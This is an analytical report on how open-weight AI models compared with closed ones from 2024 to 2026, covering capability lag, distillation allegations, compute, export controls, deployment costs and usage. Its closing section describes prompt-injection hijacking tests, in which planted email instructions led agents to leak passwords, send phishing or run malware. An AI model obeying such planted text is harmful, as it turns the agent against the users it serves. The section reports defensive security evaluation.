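The lag in general ability shrank up to July 2024. Open-weight models had needed well over a year to reach GPT-4's level, but Llama 3.1 405B was at most 71 days behind the best closed model. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the gap had narrowed over two years, but it was comparing with the earlier, longer lag. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

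Near-parity lasted 51 days, until OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. R1 then brought open-weight models to within about four months of closed ones. That was a fast response to a major advance, but it brought them no closer than Llama 3.1 had.

The lag in general ability stopped shrinking in 2025 and probably grew. In Epoch AI's scores, the July update of Qwen3-235B reached 145.8, less than two points behind Grok 4's 147.4. By December, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5, while DeepSeek-V3.2, the best-known new open-weight model, scored 146.5, still marginally below the seven-and-a-half-month-old o3. The scores are uncertain by several points, so V3.2 and o3 are effectively tied, but the seven-point difference from Gemini is harder to attribute to that uncertainty. The private and public benchmarks, tracked separately, both show the lag growing after January 2025. METR's time horizons show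 the same trend. The closed model most similar to R1 was three months older than R1, while the one most similar to Kimi K2 Thinking was more than eight months older.

Particular skills followed their own course. By the developers' figures, web search is the clearest case of a gap that closed in 2025, and tool-calling scores were already close by the summer. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, which shortened to four to seven only in 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

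In bug fixing, the score gap was about the same at the end of 2025 as at the beginning. By the commonly quoted scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 in December was slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4 from May and slightly worse than GPT-5 from August, so it was four to six months behind. In computer use, the gap widened during 2025 and nearly closed only when Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026.

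## Distillation and computing power: how far the catch-up depended on others

Open-weight developers could stay within months of closed ones by working out the same methods themselves or by training on closed models' outputs. A developer that only copies has to wait for someone else's better model, so it can narrow the gap but not close it. One with its own methods, data and computing power could catch up or move ahead. The open-weight agents of 2024 and 2025 probably came from a mix of copying and independent work, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

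### What a student model gets from its teacher

In distillation, the model that learns is the student, and the model whose outputs it learns from is the teacher. A developer that has the teacher's weights can use more than its text. At every step the teacher gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$. The student, whose own probabilities are $q(v)$, can learn from all of them at once by minimising

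$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$$

A customer of a closed service usually sees only the token $y$ that the teacher picked. The student then minimises $-\log q(y)$, as it would with any other text.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four things a developer can take from a stronger model: synthetic training data, written-out reasoning, cleaner data, and grades for another model's answers. In the invented courier task, a stronger model could play the agent while the developer records every tool call and result. A student model trained on those recordings would pick up habits such as checking whether a booking went through before trying again. The stronger model could also explain why it refused the refund, remove recordings with mistakes, or grade the student's own attempts.

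People who train models disagree that most of the ability comes from distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point. It attributes the big gains to later reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and describes another model's runs as harmful at that stage. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also argues that distillation helps mainly in fine-tuning and the stage just before it. He doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest closed models as graders, because grading is messy and those models cost too much.

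In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, reinforcement learning barely helped a small Qwen model until it had trained on example runs. A model the size of Kimi K2 starts out much stronger and may need the examples less. The teacher model also doesn't have to be closed, since the best one in those experiments was the open-weight GLM-4.7.

### Licensed teachers and borrowed web text

Much distillation is uncontroversial. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, counts it as authorised when a company distils its own models, as Z.ai did with its GLM-4.5 specialists, or when an open model's licence permits it. Such borrowing now also goes from China to the United States. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model.

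A developer can also collect another model's text by accident. DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding synthetic text from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training.

Distilled examples are most useful in fine-tuning data. DeepSeek says R1's training started with thousands of worked examples, collected partly by prompting models and partly from a sister model, R1-Zero, and that people cleaned up the results. R1 also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes these statements but finds that they don't fully explain where the data for turning V3 into R1 came from.

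### The allegations against Chinese developers

The dispute is about systematically collecting model outputs against a provider's terms. In January 2025, days after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it did not publish the evidence.

Anthropic has published much more. It does not sell Claude in China, and it alleges that the developers below got access through resellers running thousands of fraudulent accounts. The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the September figure from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

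| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Published | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 | agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | September 2026 | reasoning, agent tasks, software engineering |

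For the February cases, Anthropic relied on network addresses, account records and sometimes confirmation from other companies. It matched some records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced others to particular DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the findings to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

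The three February cases should be considered separately because their volumes differ so much. CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It finds that even a third of that would be far more than R1's fine-tuning data, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek made fewer than 1% of the exchanges. If they were all about equally long, its share was between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. Moonshot's share would be roughly 30 to 80 billion and MiniMax's 120 to 310 billion, which is plenty for fine-tuning.

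Alibaba's alleged campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. Closed developers usually hide their models' reasoning, so Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. It then used the transcripts to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The dates fit only partly, because Anthropic counted the 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026, whereas Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models released in February and March. Those models may have learned from earlier exchanges, which the 151 million figure doesn't include.

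In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of serving Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi, and of keeping the exchanges for training. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of exchanges tied to Moonshot at more than 23 million. OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Outside researchers have since raised similar suspicions about Kimi and GLM-5.2, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*. Moonshot did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report that it had moved on to Google's and Meta's models.

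### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

There is very little research on how much distillation contributed to the catch-up. A clean test would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI found meaningful gains on particular benchmarks in limited measurements of public distilled models. Anthropic reports significant gains in agent work, coding and reasoning from its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Neither result shows how much of the catch-up came from distillation, in months or in points.

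The indirect evidence is ambiguous. CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't go to such trouble to distil models if they gained nothing from it. That is true, but the gain could just be that distilled data is cheaper than the alternative. The Zyphra developer thinks Chinese developers use models instead of human experts mainly because models cost far less, and expects that China could quickly build an industry of human experts if it had to. Chinese models do relatively well on SWE-bench Verified and badly on ARC-AGI's puzzles, which would be expected either if coding skills are easy to distil or if the developers cared more about coding.

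Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged", which is probably the most sensible guess. A developer with no training pipeline for a skill can gain a lot quickly by distilling from the model that leads in it. Much of the rest of distillation is routine data processing that many models could do. Distillation would therefore matter more to a company just starting on agents than to one that already has thousands of working environments.

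Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* proposes another dividing line, between independent companies, which distil because they lack good data, and those inside large technology groups, which need to distil less because they can use their parent's data. Anthropic's later report on Alibaba, the largest such group in the dispute, counts against this explanation.

A distilled model also doesn't necessarily stay below its teacher. A White House memorandum of April 2026 asserts that models from unauthorised distillation campaigns match the originals only on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this recently stopped being reliably true, and gives GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills as a counterexample. If most of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning done after training on the teacher's outputs,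 there's no obvious reason it should stop at the teacher's level.

The closest thing to an experiment on the effect of distillation came in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) and Constantin. If they are right, distillation was still saving these developers time in 2026. Their account is weaker evidence about 2024 and 2025. Most of the exchanges Anthropic has reported date from 2026, and its February post gives no dates for the earlier ones.

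### Training with less computation

Open-weight developers also trained their models with little computation. These are Epoch AI's estimates of that computation, in units of $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, next to each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. An asterisk marks estimates it calls speculative.

| Model | Weights | Computation | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | closed | 21 | 126 |
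| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | closed | 33 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | open | 4.0 | 142 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | closed | 500* | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 update | open | 4.8 | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | open | 4.9 | 141 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | closed | 66* | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | open | 4.2 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | open | 4.2 | 146 |

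R1's May update matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the computation. Much of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token, so for GLM-4.5, with 32 billion active parameters and 23 trillion tokens,

$$6\times(32\times10^{9})\times(23\times10^{12})\approx4.4\times10^{24}$$

Epoch AI gives the same figure for the model's successor, GLM-4.7. A dense model with all 355 billion parameters active would have needed eleven times as much computing power.

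Efficient training doesn't rule out distillation, because the computation Claude performs as a teacher on Anthropic's servers isn't counted in the student model's training total. But gpt-oss-120b is some evidence that distillation doesn't explain everything. OpenAI was free to train it with its own best models as teachers and used about as much computation as the Chinese developers, yet it scored no higher than their models. The comparison is loose, since gpt-oss-120b has far fewer active parameters and its score is uncertain by several points.

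The totals also leave out failed experiments. Once a closed model has shown that an approach works, followers can save money by skipping many of the dead ends. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Cloutier and colleagues see the catch-up as a cycle of advances and imitation that distillation speeds up. The training methods that open-weight developers publish help in the same way. Skilled staff must matter too, since someone has to make these methods work on a small budget, but their contribution is even harder to isolate than that of distillation.

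### Chip controls and the next releases

American export controls had for years restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the chips abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. Suppliers now need a licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre that provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to the German news site KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

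That threshold would have left room for the models of 2025. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and if training achieves 40% of that, 750 of them perform $3\times10^{17}$. Kimi K2 Thinking would have taken them

$$\frac{4.2\times10^{24}}{3\times10^{17}}=1.4\times10^{7}\text{ seconds}$$

or a little over five months. GPT-5, on Epoch AI's speculative estimate, would have taken seven years. So the rule bears much harder on developers trying to train models of the size that closed companies now build, or to run many experiments at once.

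Moonshot is the most exposed, because it trains its models on rented computers abroad. Nvidia chips outside China were reportedly crucial to Kimi K3. The Business Times cites insiders who say that if Moonshot loses all foreign computing, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then come out around mid-2027. Constantin reports that the company is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

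Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not done so by the 26th. One insider said the company had hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it to early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times larger.

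A longer wait between releases would add directly to the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot were the only developer, a six-month wait would increase the lag to about eight months, and a twelve-month wait to about fourteen. Other developers can shorten the wait, and Z.ai may be better placed to do so than Moonshot because it has switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

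## What it takes to run an open-weight agent, and who did

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, but most people's own machines still couldn't run the largest open-weight agents of 2025. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, put the price of the chips at $240,000 for Kimi K2 and $2,000 for a 30-billion-parameter model. For most people, the practical way to use a large model was to pay a hosting company. This is cheap, but the customer depends on the company to run the model correctly.

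### Memory for the weights

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on the number of parameters and the precision at which the owner stores them:

$$\text{bytes}=\text{parameters}\times\frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

At 8 bits each, Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion parameters take up 1.04 terabytes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips, such as Nvidia's H200, has 1.13 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 90 gigabytes free. That space has to hold the intermediate results the model stores for the text of every task in progress, and long agent runs fill it quickly.

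At 4-bit precision, K2 takes up 520 gigabytes and leaves about 600 gigabytes free on the same server, though lower precision can make a model less accurate.

All of K2's experts have to be within reach, because each token may need different ones. The same arithmetic for three smaller models gives:

| Model | Total parameters | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 1,040 GB | 520 GB |
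| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 355 GB | 178 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 117 GB | 59 GB |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB |

At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, and the 30-billion-parameter coder fits on a good laptop.

An owner could also keep K2 in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips but slower. At 4 bits each, the 32.6 billion active parameters take up about 16 gigabytes, and the computer has to read that much for every token. If its memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, K2 can write at most six tokens a second. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and commands would need almost an hour for the writing alone. That might be fast enough for an overnight job, but probably not for someone waiting at the keyboard.

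Memory needs have grown since. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the eight-chip server can hold.

### What each kind of user could run in 2025

Pan and colleagues priced the chips for models stored at 8 bits. Their figures leave out the rest of the computer, the network and the staff.

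| Who could plausibly buy it | Chips | Price | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual | one RTX 5090, a 32 GB gaming card | $2,000 | Qwen3-30B |
| A small firm | two 80 GB A100s | $30,000 | gpt-oss-120b |
| A larger firm | six A100s | $90,000 | GLM-4.5 |
| A large firm or a hosting company | sixteen A100s | $240,000 | Kimi K2 |

Individuals could run a working agent on their own computers, though it was much less capable than the models whose scores came close to Claude's. Jain ran 30-billion-parameter models with 4-bit weights on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, alongside a browser and an editor. The weights fitted, but long coding sessions and the other programs used up the remaining memory, so the laptop often had to use its much slower disk.

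Jain had first tried pooling two laptops over Wi-Fi to run a larger model. One restart sent 8.7 gigabytes from one machine to the other and took about five minutes. The setup was fast enough for chat but too slow for a coding agent, which has to call the model again after every tool result.

A firm can either buy chips or pay for a service. Pan and colleagues assumed that sixteen A100s running K2 produce 800 tokens a second during office hours, or about 507 million tokens a month. A firm that would otherwise buy those tokens from Claude Opus 4 would recover the cost of the chips in under nine months. With GPT-5, which was far cheaper, it would take almost six years.

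That comparison leaves out the cheaper option of paying someone else to host an open-weight model. *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, a results page from Princeton University's HAL agent tests, lists hosted prices of $0.60 per million input tokens and $1.70 per million output tokens. At those prices, 507 million tokens a month would cost about $680, using the mix of input and output that Pan and colleagues assume. Running DeepSeek-V3.1 on your own hardware takes at least nine A100s, which cost $135,000. Even if nine chips could handle that many tokens, they would take more than 16 years to pay for themselves, before counting electricity.

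A hosting company can charge so little because it serves many customers at once. Each time its chips read the model's weights from memory, they can use them for dozens of requests, whereas a single user's agent leaves most of that capacity idle. A firm that buys its own chips anyway usually has another reason, such as a requirement to keep patient records or bank data on site.

Governments can run any of these models without special equipment. For its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. An individual could in principle do the same for an afternoon. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, eight cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use.

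Smaller models had improved by 2026, but the best models still needed large machines. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best model that ran on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that ran on a single chip scored 23 points below.

### Hosted copies that behave differently

Paying a host solves the memory problem, but the hosted copy may perform worse than the original. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI acknowledges that K2's performance varied between hosting companies and that customers could not easily check this. Moonshot therefore published a test. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. The comparison covers whether the model called a tool when it should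 have, and what the call contained.

The engineer who tried to reproduce K2's tool calling on vLLM used this test. The first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls, against about 1,290 on Moonshot's service, and the engineer traced the losses to three faults, none of them in the weights:

1. *A missing marker.* A prompt for K2 has to end with a marker that opens the model's turn. vLLM left it out, so K2 often just continued the text instead of calling a tool. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a model's files explicitly declare, and K2's files didn't declare this one.
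2. *Garbled history.* vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure. K2's template expected plain text and printed the structure into the prompt.
3. *A strict reader.* vLLM expected the label on each tool call to follow an exact format and discarded any call whose label didn't. K2 sometimes copied a different format from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting old labels before the model sees them.

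After Moonshot corrected K2's files, 1,007 of the 1,325 calls in the next run were valid, or 76%. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered, which Moonshot prevents on its own service with a module called the "enforcer". At that success rate, an agent that couldn't retry would complete a ten-call task without an error only 6% of the time. Most harnesses return the error and let the model try again, so the agent can usually still finish the task, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

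The problem continued into 2026. Moonshot investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking and found that many came from wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its next token. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also reports "widespread" differences between hosting companies' services and Moonshot's own. With K2.6, Moonshot released a broader set of six checks. One uses long mathematics problems, because damage from low-precision storage may not show up in short answers. Hosting companies can run the full set, which takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, but most customers don't have the means to.

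Moonshot measures other hosts against its own paid service, so it gains when customers distrust them. The vLLM engineer's results still make Moonshot's complaint credible, and CAISI warns that tests run through outside hosts might give different results.

### Staff and upkeep

Someone has to find and repair setup faults. Jain found that a setup that worked for one model often failed for the next. On one machine, a missing compiler made the serving software switch without warning to a different method of running the model. On another, the wrong driver could freeze the whole computer. A change to the installation script for one model removed files that another model needed to start.

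After all this, about 5% of 2,816 logged turns still ended in a technical error, such as an empty reply or a broken connection. One person's records aren't enough to estimate a general failure rate, but they show what kind of work people take on when they run a downloaded model themselves.

In a survey that Mozilla and the research firm SlashData ran in 2026, more developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both. But open models made it into live products 12 percentage points less often. When 1,411 developers named their difficulties with open models, 27% chose infrastructure costs, 24% maintenance, 23% the complexity of deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

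Mozilla concludes that the obstacle is tooling rather than budget. It notes that larger companies put closed models into production more often than small ones do, but don't do so more often with open models. Cost was still the most common complaint, but people who had given up on open models named it no more often than those who still used them. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate these difficulties, but it may prefer to blame a problem that better software could fix.

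### Licences

Licence terms were a much smaller obstacle. DeepSeek released R1 and V3.1, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5, under the MIT licence. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is nearly as permissive. It adds a right to use the developer's relevant patents and requires people who change the files to say so.

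Moonshot's licence for Kimi is the MIT licence with one extra condition. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the model's name. A user quotes this condition in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a discussion on the forum of the coding company Cursor.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 is stricter. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse. Everyone else must follow Meta's list of forbidden uses, and those who distribute the model or a product that contains it must display "Built with Llama".

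An individual or small firm would never reach Moonshot's or Meta's licence thresholds. Large companies can, but someone outside may have to notice which model they are using. Cursor released its Composer 2 model in March 2026, and users spotted references to Kimi in a web address. Someone asked in a forum post why the announcement hadn't named Kimi K2.5, as the licence seemed to require. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

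### The price of a finished task

Open-weight models usually cost much less per token than the best closed ones. In August 2026, DeepSeek charged 28 cents for V4 Flash to produce the same amount of output that cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). But a model that reasons longer or fails more often uses more tokens for each task it finishes.

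In 2025 this was enough to cancel DeepSeek's price advantage over a small closed model. Across 13 benchmarks, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek-V3.1 for similar performance. The model was almost certainly GPT-5 mini, the only small closed model in the evaluation, though NIST's announcement doesn't name it.

By spring 2026 the result had largely reversed. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

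An agent's cost depends heavily on how the service charges for text it has already processed. The harness resends the whole history with every call, so most of the input is repeated. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new input to V4 but only $0.0145 for repeated input. OpenAI charged $0.75 and $0.075 for GPT-5.4 mini. Output cost $3.48 per million tokens from V4 and $4.50 from GPT-5.4 mini.

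Suppose an agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt and calls the model 40 times. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and the model itself writes 500 of them. If both models use the same number of tokens, the costs are:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input, 88,000 tokens | $0.15 | $0.07 |
| Repeated input, 1.87 million tokens | $0.03 | $0.14 |
| Output, 20,000 tokens | $0.07 | $0.09 |
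| Total | $0.25 | $0.30 |
| Total without a discount for repeats | $3.48 | $1.56 |

V4 is the cheaper agent only if the discount applies. The service can reuse earlier work only when the prompt begins exactly as before, so a harness that changes a timestamp near the top of the history can lose the discount for everything after it. On a private machine, such a change makes replies slower instead of more expensive. In Jain's logs, the median wait for the first word of a reply was 2.8 seconds when most of the prompt repeated earlier text and 69 seconds when the model had to read a long prompt from the start.

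CAISI's cost figures also leave out failures, because they average only over tasks that both models solved. If a user can tell when an attempt has failed and tries again, the expected cost of a finished task is

$$\frac{\text{cost of one attempt}}{\text{chance of success}}$$

In Princeton's tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 20% of the tasks in CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce the results of published research from its code, so each success cost five times as much as an attempt, on average. Even so, no other agent in those tests was both cheaper and more accurate.

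Open-weight models were clearly cheaper to run than the strongest closed models in 2026. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reports that Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index cost 3 cents for V4-Flash and 86 cents for Kimi K3, both open-weight, compared with $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5, both closed. The article says these figures cover the whole set of tests, but they must be averages per task, since running K2 Thinking through an earlier version cost more than $1,000. V4-Flash scored 50 and K3 scored 57, two points less than Fable 5 by Mozilla's count. K3 came close to the best closed models for about a quarter to half the cost.

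Prices for hosted models can also rise. Mozilla notes that on 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old ones. Customers of a closed model have to accept such an increase or switch models, but DeepSeek's customers can look for another company that hosts the same weights.

### Downloads

Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. But a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, according to CAISI.

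K2 Thinking was downloaded less than R1 despite being a much better agent, so downloads evidently don't follow ability. The two models need similar amounts of storage, so size doesn't explain the difference either. Many people probably downloaded R1 out of curiosity after it caused a sensation in the press and on the stock market. Size may explain part of why gpt-oss was downloaded more than K2 Thinking, since the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on an ordinary computer.

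A download count is a poor measure of use. A hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated system may download the same files every day. Many people also download a model, try it and never use it again.

### Traffic through model routers

Better evidence of use comes from routing services, which pass customers' requests to many models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, one of the largest of these services. Open-weight models' share grew steadily to about a third of all tokens by late 2025. The share from Chinese open-weight models rose from a weekly low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

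Roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, so most of that traffic wasn't agent work. Programming made up 15 to 20%, which was only about 5 to 7% of OpenRouter's total traffic. Closed models handled most of the coding, and Anthropic received more than 60% of the spending on it for most of the period. Chinese models were used more for technical work than open-weight models overall, with 39% of their tokens going to programming and technology and 33% to roleplay.

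These categories are rough, because a program assigned them from the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of requests. OpenRouter's data also leaves out models that people run on their own machines, which Aubakirova and colleagues say hides much of the use of small models. Customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are missing too, so the figures probably overstate the open-weight share of the whole market.

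Cloutier and colleagues go further, saying that nobody used R1 for "any economically valuable work". This is surely an exaggeration, since DeepSeek's models processed 14 trillion tokens on OpenRouter alone in the year to November 2025. But the claim fits the evidence that open-weight models were popular before they were commonly used as agents. They think this changed with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

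Open-weight models' share of traffic was much higher in 2026. On the gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, their share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). On OpenRouter, eight of the top ten models by tokens that August were open-weight. Tunguz puts their share there at 69% in a later snapshot (*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*).

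Vercel's December figure of 7% is far below the one-third that OpenRouter reported at about the same time, which shows how much the result depends on a service's customers. Router users can switch models easily and tend to watch prices, so they are likely to move to a cheaper model sooner than a company with a contract.

A share of tokens is also very different from a share of spending. If open-weight models handled 69% of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed ones, they would account for only 18% of spending. Request counts can mislead too, because one agent can send hundreds of requests for a single task. That caveat applies to DeepSeek, which overtook Google as the most requested developer on OpenRouter on 3 August 2026, according to Mozilla.

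### Products built on open-weight models

These figures miss some use of open-weight models because customers see only the finished product. The best-documented case is Composer 2, from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company compared several base models on their knowledge of code and how efficiently they would run, and chose Kimi K2.5.

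The researchers first trained the model further on a large amount of text, mostly code. Then they used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, in the same harness that customers use. Training in that harness avoids the mismatch that makes many open-weight models do worse in other people's software. They also rewarded the model for finishing easy jobs quickly and penalised habits that annoy programmers, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

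Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's own harness. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the model went into the Kimi base and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Still, starting from that base meant Cursor didn't have to train a trillion-parameter model from scratch.

Other companies use open-weight models for simpler work. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs DevRev, a business-software company, told Gillin that these models were almost as accurate as the leading closed models on DevRev's own benchmark of office tasks. Dhruv Amin of Anything, a company whose software builds apps, said that "most agent work isn't hard" and compared using a top model for it to chartering a jet to cross the street. Both companies sell products that become more profitable when models get cheaper, but the two men's view is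 consistent with the shift in traffic. It also suggests that many buyers chose models that were good enough for the job, whether or not those models had caught up with the best closed ones.

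## Hijacked agents, removable safeguards and misuse

Companies that run open-weight agents, and everyone else those agents could affect, have to consider security as well as accuracy and price. An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, turning it against the person who runs it. The person running the agent may also intend harm. Better training can help against hijacking because the user wants that training to work, but a malicious user wants to remove the model's safety training, and anyone who has the weights can do so.

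### Agents that follow planted instructions

An agent receives its user's request and the material it reads as text in the same prompt, so it can mistake an instruction in an email for one from its user. In the tests NIST describes, an agent works on an ordinary task with simulated tools and comes across data containing a malicious instruction. For example, it might be summarising a week's email when one message tells it to send the user's password to a stranger. The agent counts as hijacked if it carries out the malicious instruction.

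CAISI tested for agent hijacking in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

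The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked. If it compares average success rates, the American rate was at most about 8%, since DeepSeek's can't have exceeded 100%. Even low rates matter for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text. Suppose a planted instruction works 1% of the time on one agent and 12% of the time on another. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for the first agent and 72% for the second.

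CAISI got a very different result in July 2026, when none of its attacks hijacked Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 in a simulated workspace containing emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, chose the most effective one for each malicious task and hiding place, and then measured its success on separate scenarios.

CAISI also used software that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. That comparison covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks. The closed models also ran with their developers' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a user's own server.

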